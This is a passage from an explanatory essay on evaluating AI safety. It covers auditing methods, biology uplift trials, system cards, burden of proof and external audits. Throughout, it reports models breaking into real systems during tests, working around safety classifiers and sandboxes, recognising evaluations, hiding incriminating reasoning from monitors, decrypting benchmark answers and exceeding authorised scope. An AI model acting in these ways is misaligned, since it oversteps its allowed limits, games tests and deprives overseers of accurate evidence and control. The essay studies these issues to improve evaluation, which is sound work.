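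One reader of the post objected that auditing games may underrate the value of examining internals. Companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, so a real model's words may reveal less than those of a research model with a planted secret. The worry is reasonable, and it would mean that black-box methods such as prefilling work less well on commercial models. AuditBench offers only partial support, because stronger training against confession made models harder to audit but also made white-box tools less effective.

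Nanda's position seems more convincing than the view that only internals can be trusted. The formal argument shows that behaviour in tests a model recognises as tests can't settle its motive, but not that current interpretability tools can. A probe for deception must also be trained and checked on examples of real deception, and researchers mostly have models that they told or trained to lie. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

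### When nothing turns up

Suppose the white-box evaluator spends the week inside the pharmacy's model and finds no sign of a preference among painkillers. The arithmetic is the same as for a red team's failed attack. If the search would find a real preference with probability c and raise a false alarm with probability f, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden preference by

(1 − c) / (1 − f)

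Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden preference, and the search never raises false alarms. If the search finds 90% of hidden preferences, a clean result reduces the suspicion to about 1%. If it finds 22%, the average success rate across tools on AuditBench's hardest models, the suspicion falls only to 8%. If the detection rate is unknown, the evaluator can't tell how much a clean result should reduce the suspicion.

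There are good reasons to fear that c is low. Autoencoder features often have gaps, as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* also warns, so there may be no feature for the preference. If there is one, the evaluator may read its label without connecting it to the preference. If the preference affects only questions about back pain, it may leave no trace in activations recorded on questions about coughs.

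If the evaluator finds a suspicious feature, suppresses it and sees the assistant stop favouring one brand, the supplier needs to explain the result. The evaluator also knows what to ask and can confirm the bias by ordinary testing. Examining a model's internals is therefore probably more useful for suggesting where to look than for declaring the model free of problems.

### What would settle it

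A fair comparison would randomly assign equally skilled auditors to black-box or white-box access, with the same time and computing power. Some models would have hidden faults and others would have none, and the auditors wouldn't know which. They would gain points for finding real faults and lose points for reporting faults that don't exist.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) has several of these elements. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only query medical prediction models, some with planted flaws, and the researchers made flawed and clean models respond in the same format. In a secondary condition, the auditor also saw the weights of two clean networks. But the researchers had planted the flaws in the software around the models, not in the weights. They could therefore use this condition to check for false accusations, but not to test whether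 seeing the weights helps an auditor find a flaw.

The comparison would also have to be large. If black-box auditors find half the faults, about 385 independent audits per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. AuditBench ran 896 searches with each tool, but on only 14 behaviours, so its results could change considerably with a different set of behaviours. The comparison should also include faults that arose by accident in ordinary training, since planted ones may be easier to detect by looking inside a model.

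If white-box auditors then found many faults that the others missed, without flagging more clean models as faulty, looking inside would clearly add evidence. If they didn't, even with good tools and capable investigators, evaluators would do better to spend their time on testing.

That result still wouldn't settle the dispute about motive, because it concerns faults that auditors can recognise once they find them. To settle it, researchers would need to take two models that pass the same tests equally well and predict before release, from internals alone, which one would behave worse when it no longer detected a test. Deployment records would then have to confirm such predictions repeatedly.

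## Is safety a property of the model or of its setting?

Even with a complete account of how the pharmacy's model behaves and why, the chief pharmacist couldn't tell whether it is safe, because safety also depends on its setting. The same model, with the same scores and internal activity, could run behind dose-checking software in one place and answer strangers on an unsupervised website in another. The same answer can also help or harm depending on who reads it. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets and someone who means to poison a relative both need to know what amount is poisonous.

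Some researchers conclude that nobody can certify a model as safe apart from its setting. Others reply that certain abilities are dangerous in almost any setting, and that a developer who publishes a model gives up control of the setting.

### The case for the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their clearest example is phishing, in which an email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline, because the harm comes from the page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write any emails.

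Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help spread disinformation.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, like the scanners that already filter email. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal more about the user's intent than any single request. Because they think people can always misuse a model, they see no point in testing whether misuse is possible, and would instead use red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers can now do.

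Safety engineers reached a similar position long before chatbots. They used to assess a system by testing each part and adding up the results, but found that this fails when software and people interact freely. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applies this lesson to AI by dividing evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the context than the last.

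| Layer | What evaluators study | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts | How often the assistant gives a wrong dose, and whether it does worse in Polish than in English |
| Human interaction | People using the system | Whether patients understand the answer, and whether they trust it too much |
| Systemic impact | The society, economy and environment around it | Whether hundreds of pharmacies that use the same model all make the same mistake |

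They call tests at the capability layer "critical, but insufficient". Such tests can give early warning of a harm, but the other layers determine whether it happens. They surveyed safety evaluations up to October 2023 and found few at the two outer layers, which are slower and more expensive to study. Some effects on society also appear only once a great many people use a system.

### The case for the model

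Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They accept that a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also direct their argument mainly at misuse and claim less about accidents and other failures, which is a large concession. If the pharmacy's model tends to guess when a parent leaves out a child's weight, every pharmacy that buys it has the same problem. The supplier can correct it once, which is surely better than leaving hundreds of pharmacies to guard against it separately.

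Cullen (2024) makes the modest version of this case in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help.

The argument is stronger when the supplier publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy without the dose-checking software or the pharmacist, or retrain it to stop refusing requests. The pharmacy's safety case doesn't cover those copies, and the supplier can't recall them.

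Narayanan and Kapoor would respond by asking about *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other tools. They report that in 2024 open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a substantial amount in creating sexual images of people without their consent. The concept is sound, but marginal risk still depends partly on the model. The finding about software flaws reflected how good models were at finding them in 2024, and OpenAI has since tightened its controls because its models have become much better at hacking.

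Models also get more information about their setting than they did in 2024. An agent that writes the email and also builds the fake login page has good evidence of fraud. A determined attacker can split the work between several accounts, so the extra information probably helps more against careless criminals than skilled ones.

Both sides could accept that the expected harm depends on both the model and its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it changes with the setting, so most models have no single level of risk. But a model is safe in its own right if the expected harm is acceptable in every setting where it could plausibly be used. For a program that can only add numbers, the harm is acceptable in almost every setting. For the pharmacy's model, it is acceptable only in some, and where the model is used depends on the supplier. A supplier that keeps the weights on its own servers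 can exclude the worst settings, but one that publishes them has to show that the model is acceptable in nearly any setting people could build.

### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to adjust a benchmark's refusal rates for how often people make each kind of request:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below shows the results recomputed from their inputs.

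| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Answered requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

Two of these differ from the published results. For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, but Yu and colleagues print 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.009, but they print 0.0012. Swapping the two request frequencies gives their figures exactly, so they seem to have put either the frequencies or the results in the wrong rows. The error changes which category comes first, but their main point still holds because exposure varies by a factor of about 800, while the rate of answering varies only by a factor of nine.

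Exposure is still a poor measure of harm, mainly because it leaves out severity. If one bad answer about self-harm did as much damage as 1,000 answers with sexual content, self-harm would move from the bottom of the table to the top. The formula also counts every answer as a failure and every refusal as a success, although a kind and sensible reply to someone thinking of self-harm is better than a refusal. It assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, and that the pharmacy's patients ask the same things as WildChat's users. Because it is an average, it also gives almost no weight to a request that only one person in a billion makes, even if that person is trying to start an epidemic.

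Yu and colleagues include severity in a second example, about American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the study's standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59% and Claude's at 3%, and they estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's total potential harm is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's.

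Dividing their estimates of harm by the number of conversations reverses the order. Claude Sonnet 5 scores about 0.52 per conversation and GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.34, because the measure counts how far each answer falls short. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation, and a public health official would want the total. Neither should rely on these numbers, which Yu and colleagues offer as an illustration. They assumed how often teenagers ask, and the grades given by a language model matched an expert's on only 77% of a sample of 30.

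### Testing a person and a model together

Exposure estimates leave out what the user does with an answer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, have the same complaint about red-teaming, which usually stops once the model produces something harmful. Nobody checks whether a person could act on the text, or could have got as far with a search engine. They recommend uplift trials, summarised by the ratio

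U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A value of 1 means the model makes no difference. They also want evaluators to test the model alone, to find out whether people add anything to its answers or just pass them on.

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other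 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for all three tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
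| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

For the three tasks together, U is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This doesn't prove that the models didn't help, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then checking whether the data exclude it. With their example threshold of a fivefold increase, this trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of it for novices, but it can't show whether they fell short of a doubling.

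There were also signs of a smaller benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they devised afterwards to pool all the tasks, the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Tests on a computer gave a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered hard biology questions and solved design problems, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The models often did better alone than with a novice. The contrast supports Weidinger and colleagues, because a model's ability to answer a question doesn't guarantee that a novice can get the answer from it or use it successfully in a laboratory.

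The trial only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that information is easy to find and that the practical steps are the hard part. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without any instruction, which surprised the researchers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial also did not require participants to obtain a laboratory and materials, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the real obstacle.

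### What the trial implies for newer models

Several new models came out while the trial was running, and the ones it tested are now more than a year old. How far the result applies to newer models depends on why so few people succeeded.

Suppose a novice needs both correct advice and the skill to carry it out. If the models gave correct advice 20% of the time and novices could carry out correct advice 26% of the time, 5.2% would succeed. A newer model that was right 90% of the time would raise this to about 23%. But the trial would also show 5.2% success if the advice was right 80% of the time and novices could carry it out only 6.5% of the time. In that case, perfect advice would raise success only to 6.5%.

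The evidence points at least partly to bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after rereading the participants' conversations. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, including on which DNA fragments to use and how to join them. The 5.2% therefore can't be treated as an upper limit for current models, but only another trial can measure whether more novices would now succeed.

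The participants' skill with the models matters too. Two-fifths of the group with language models never uploaded a picture of their work, though a photograph of sick cells might have got them better help. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, and so may understate what people could do with more practice or better tools. Hong and colleagues also say their result isn't an estimate of the worst case.

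It also concerns only novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points to the different danger that AI agents let experts test far more biological designs than before. A trial with experts would be harder to run because they are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

The trial's most lasting contribution may be the internet-only group, since nobody had a good estimate of how novices would do without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found a larger effect, a fivefold uplift, forecasters would associate it with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

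Righetti would like a trial about every six months, with cheaper benchmarks in between. He accepts that this works only if developers can reverse a release. A company that hosts its model can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial result, though this means a few months of higher risk. That isn't possible once a company has published the weights, so it needs the evidence before release.

### The test environment is a setting too

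All this assumes that a model does no harm until its developer releases it. That assumption failed several times in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability, in some cases because people had set up the test environment wrongly.

An evaluation of dangerous abilities can be a riskier setting than ordinary use. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators often switch off its safeguards, give it powerful tools and push it to keep trying. They may run many copies at once. The people at risk are outsiders who never agreed to take part and don't know the test is happening.

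These incidents don't settle the dispute, because the damage required both a model that could hack and a badly sealed environment. The incidents do show that evaluators owe others the same kind of argument they ask of developers. Before the test, someone should state that the model can't reach any real system, try hard to disprove that claim, and arrange for a person to notice and stop the test if the model does reach one.

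Sealing the environment makes an evaluation less realistic, because a model cut off from the internet can't do some of the things it would do in use. An imitation internet may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Evaluators have to contain an evaluation more carefully as they make it more realistic.

The pharmacy's red team attacks a copy of the assistant that no patients use. If the copy is still connected to the dispensary, a dose that a tester tricks it into approving could be packed for a real patient. Someone should check for that connection before testing begins.

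## How a release decision uses the four kinds of evidence

By the time the supplier offers the pharmacy a model, the developer has usually decided that the model is safe enough to release and published its reasons in a system card. Like a safety case, the card contains claims and evidence, but readers often have to work out for themselves how the evidence supports the claims.

### Three conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5

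Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states three conclusions plainly enough to take apart:

- The model lacks "CB-2" capabilities, which means it can't stand in for the rare experts someone would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.
- AI hasn't produced a sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's research and development.
- The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, is low.

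Anthropic bases part of this on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, so some of the evidence is in its *System Card* (2026) for that model, published three weeks before. The table combines evidence from both documents.

| Conclusion | Benchmarks | Red-teaming | Internal evidence | Contextual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CB-2 capabilities | Automated biology tests | Long conversations about biological weapons | None in the summaries | Exercises run by people |
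| No doubling of pace | METR's five tasks | None in the summaries | None in the summaries | Anthropic's measures of its own pace |
| Low risk from misalignment | Scores on an automated audit | Simulated temptations, hidden instructions | Readings of activations during tests | Monitoring of use inside Anthropic, reports of incidents |

In one of the biology tests, the model predicts whether an altered virus shell will still package its genetic material. If the model performed as well as it could, a low score is fair evidence that it can't do that part of an expert's job, but a high score wouldn't show that it can do the rest of the job.

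The exercises with people are more relevant to the claim. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Sixteen participants worked with the model in each of two scenarios. Thirteen in one and 14 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without it. Yet no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. The participants' estimates suggest that the model saves a lot of time, but measuring how much would require a control group. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion more directly, but an attacker could spend months on a plan instead of 16 hours.

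Opus 5.5 also handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did. This is evidence about whether the released model will help someone who asks, not about CB-2, which concerns what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

Anthropic's main argument about CB-2 is that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and has several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. This is reasonable if the verdict on Mythos 5.1 was right, but Anthropic held that verdict "with some uncertainty". The argument also gets weaker each time it is repeated, because modest gains compound. If each of ten releases is 7% more capable than the last, the tenth is almost twice as capable as the original model.

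Anthropic's measures of its own pace are the most relevant evidence for the second conclusion, but the company both chooses and calculates them. Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its view. METR (2026) had ten working days of API access to Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model on a limited budget. METR wanted to know whether AI was "dramatically" accelerating research at Anthropic, and says it didn't set out to verify any threshold in the company's policies. A finding of no dramatic acceleration is consistent with a speedup by a factor of 1.2, and perhaps also by a factor of 2, so it only weakly supports the specific claim about doubling.

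The evidence on misalignment is the most varied. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores to date on the automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. These scores support a ranking of models on such scenarios, but they don't show that the best model is safe enough. The tests with hidden instructions show how easily an outsider could hijack the model, which is a different danger from the model misbehaving by itself.

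The internal evidence makes the audit harder to rely on, because in 36% of the Opus 5.5 transcripts it linked the model's suspicion of being tested to a choice the model made. As cheema points out, evaluators could still trust their tests if a model behaved the same whether or not it suspected it was being tested.

Monitoring covers real work, so it avoids much of this problem. Inside Anthropic, monitors detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That rate includes only the cases the monitors detected, and at a million completions a day there could still be almost 100 of them daily.

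Anthropic changed its rating of alignment risk because of accidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relied on an earlier assessment that the risk was "very low". By September the company had raised this to "low", because it had become less certain after the discovery that its models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes further incidents, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the break-ins. The discovered cases show that Claude does such things, but they can't show how many others went undiscovered.

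### When two results count as one

Anthropic sets out the full argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, as eight main claims. The third is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning that the models don't have dangerous tendencies that show up nearly everywhere but that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons:

| Source of evidence | How unlikely it makes the problem |
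|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

None of the four supports "very unlikely" by itself. Together they can, but how much they add depends on how far they overlap.

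Suppose the pharmacy's assistant passes two safety tests, A and B, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, so an unsafe assistant is a fifth as likely to pass as a safe one. The combined ratio is

Λ(A and B) = Λ(A) × P(passes B | passed A, unsafe) / P(passes B | passed A, safe)

If the tests are independent once we know whether the assistant is safe, the second factor is also 0.2 and the combined ratio is 0.04. A chief pharmacist who began with even odds would put the chance that the assistant is unsafe at about 4%. But if B only repeats A, an assistant that passed A is certain to pass B, so the second factor is 1, the combined ratio is still 0.2, and the chance is about 17%.

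Most pairs of tests fall somewhere in between, often because they share a flaw. Imagine that safe assistants always pass, and that 15% of unsafe ones recognise every test and behave well until it ends. The other 85% get through any one test about 6% of the time, independently. A single test then has a likelihood ratio of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06, or about 0.2, just as before. After k tests the ratio is

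Λ = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06ᵏ

which is 0.153 after two tests and never falls below 0.15. The second test achieves very little, and a hundred more would achieve almost nothing, because the only unsafe assistants left are the ones that no test of this kind can catch.

The first and fourth reasons in the Risk Report probably overlap in this way. If Anthropic's experience with earlier models came partly from similar tests, a model that recognises tests could have made both reasons look stronger than they are. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The third reason seems more independent, since Anthropic can examine its training process without relying on how the finished model behaves in a test.

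According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.2's abilities weaken the fourth reason, but says its conclusion still holds because it had more support than it needed. This is a good answer only if the remaining reasons don't depend on the fourth.

Tests can also share a judge, as when Claude models grade the transcripts of other Claude models. Claude also reviewed the risk assessment in the August report and the alignment assessment in the card for Mythos 5.1. A shared answer key causes the same problem. If both of the pharmacy's tests take their answers from a formulary with a misprinted dose, an assistant that repeats the misprint passes both.

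The results for Mythos 5.2 show how hard it can be to tell whether two trends are separate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where the model could solve most tasks only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That fall is too large to be due to chance. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model may have become more obedient or better at recognising a test, and repeating the test wouldn't show which. Records of ordinary work would be more informative,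 because there the model has no test to recognise.

### Astra released, Astra shelved

OpenAI made a different case for releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that Astra has the dangerous ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI calls this level of ability "Critical", so the case for release depends on safeguards and on the model's behaviour.

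OpenAI describes several layers of protection against cyber abuse. It trains the model to refuse abusive requests, uses classifiers to check what passes through the system, and looks for abuse afterwards. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, as probes do.

Much of the other evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is harder to jailbreak, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. These comparisons support the claim that Astra is an improvement, but they can't establish that it is safe enough, especially since it could do more damage than Sol when it misbehaves.

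OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This could skew the comparison of flags. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and a monitor that reads their reasoning caught 80 cases with Sol but only 40 with Astra, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Astra mostly evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, and it also did better in other alignment tests. Still, the improvement in flags would be more convincing with an estimate of how many cases the monitor missed for each model.

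On 22 September, after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original test wrongly. It also added results on updated versions of its alignment tests. Publishing corrections is good practice, but buyers who relied on the first version of the card should check it again, particularly if they plan to use Astra for health-related work.

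OpenAI didn't release the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company dropped the release after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Feffer and colleagues had found no comparable decision in the six red-teaming exercises they studied, so this case is useful evidence that developers sometimes act on bad results.

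OpenAI needed less evidence to shelve GPT-6.1 than to release GPT-6, because a failed test is more conclusive than a passed one. To release a model, the developer has to argue that each remaining problem is rare, mild or contained.

### The burden of proof

Many test results are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign, and the model scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people, which are both fair objections. Whether an inconclusive result should delay a release depends on whether the developer must show that the model is safe before releasing it. If it must, it has to find a better test first. A developer that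 acts only when tests show danger can go ahead with the release.

The clearest example concerns Anthropic's claim about the pace of its research. Shortly before Mythos 5.2 came out, according to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of METR's statistical model, the factor was 2 or more. Anthropic's policy has a threshold at 2, and the company stated that internal use of Mythos 5.2 didn't reach it. (METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close.)

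Both sides could agree on every number and still disagree about the decision, because it depends on who has the burden of proof. An estimate of 1.88 isn't enough for critics to show that Anthropic crossed the threshold of 2, but Anthropic can't show that it didn't, because the interval isn't entirely below 2.

The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies when the company observes *or expects* that much acceleration, and Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from future models. thezvi thinks current models had already met the threshold. The data he cites make that plausible but don't establish it.

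That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has moved away from a strict burden on the developer. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that version 3 dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company may leave less careful ones with the most capable models. But every company can use the same argument, including the least careful.

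A developer can also shift the burden of proof by changing what counts as dangerous. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold was significant help to people who want to cause harm, and the new one is replacing scarce world-class experts. A model can now give substantial help without crossing it. Anthropic may be right that the shortage of such experts is the main obstacle, but the change made it easier to conclude that a model was below the threshold without new evidence about the model. Discussing the Mythos 5.2 card, thezvi asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind. A developer could answer that question by publishing its decision rule before running the tests.

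In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, which would require developers to argue for safety before the finished model exists. This year's break-ins during testing are a good reason to do this. The proposal would also partly answer Feakins and colleagues' objection that safety cases for AI start too late. But developers would have to predict the abilities of a model that nobody has tested, so their argument would have to rely more on containment and stopping rules.

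Both companies have recently delayed training to put better protections in place first. OpenAI paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. In November, Anthropic postponed the first main stage of training its next generation of models until January 2027. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company first wants better protection for its models' weights and higher alignment standards, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied. Dario Amodei wrote that the decision was precautionary and not prompted by any incident. In each case the developer voluntarily accepted the burden of proof and also judged whether it had met that burden.

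The burden of proof for release needn't be the same for every user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, whose safeguards in those areas are looser. An argument good enough to justify giving a few hundred vetted laboratories access to a model may be far too weak to justify releasing it to the public.

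### Who gets to check

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. External evaluators contribute to its decisions, but the company decides what they can see and for how long. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates. These arrangements make METR dependent on the companies' cooperation for its next evaluation, though they don't mean that its findings are wrong.

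Evaluators' access to a model varies from one evaluation to another. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning, answers to a questionnaire and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. An evaluator with only the public version can't tell whether the model is unable to do something or just refuses. An evaluator who sees only finished answers can't check whether the model's reasoning mentioned the test.

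*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more formal system with four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The levels range from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. They would help readers of a card see how thorough the outside testing was, when at present they see only that outsiders "tested" a model. A ten-day test through an API would be near the bottom of the scale.

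A higher level of assurance requires access to the company as well as the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests that outsiders examine a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might have suppressed signs of something worse. They would also assess whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating the company's research. Benchmarks can't answer these questions, and outsiders would need records that only the developer has.

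Voluntary access can end whenever a company dislikes the results, which is the main argument for legislation. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, which would weaken the requirement. To address this problem, the 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, give people a way to report auditor misconduct, and restrict auditors from taking jobs with the companies they audit.

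The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or the source code. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

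A routine audit can find problems before release, while the Commission's powers are better suited to investigating a company already under suspicion. Neither law would give an auditor a better test than the developer has. If all the known tests share a flaw, even an honest and fully independent auditor who reruns them will get the same misleading result.

### Secret and public tests

An auditor also has to decide how much of a test to publish. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes two ways a model can get the answers to a public test. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can come across them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Encryption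 protects answers from accidental leaks, but not well from a capable model that can also find the key.

A secret test avoids this, but its faults are harder to find, as with FrontierMath, and a developer whose model fails can't check whether the failure was real. The same conflict affects the rest of the evidence. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with parts removed, and its October report withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from judging the withheld material.

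Evaluators can reduce the conflict by publishing only some details of the test. They can usually publish the scoring rule, the pass mark and a sample of questions, because these help readers judge the test much more than they help a model cheat. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret questions before the test. When the evaluator later retires and releases the questions, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that the evaluator didn't change them to suit the result.

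Comparing scores on public and secret questions also gives a rough measure of contamination. Suppose the pharmacy's model gets 97% on 500 public questions and 91% on 500 secret ones that pharmacists wrote to the same specification. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 6. Either the model has seen the public questions, or the secret ones are harder than the pharmacists intended. They could find out which by giving both sets to a model trained before the public questions appeared.

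Secret questions also become less reliable with use, because the supplier sees them each time the pharmacy sends them to the supplier's servers. The pharmacy should ask the supplier to promise in writing not to keep the questions or train on them, and should replace some of them every year.
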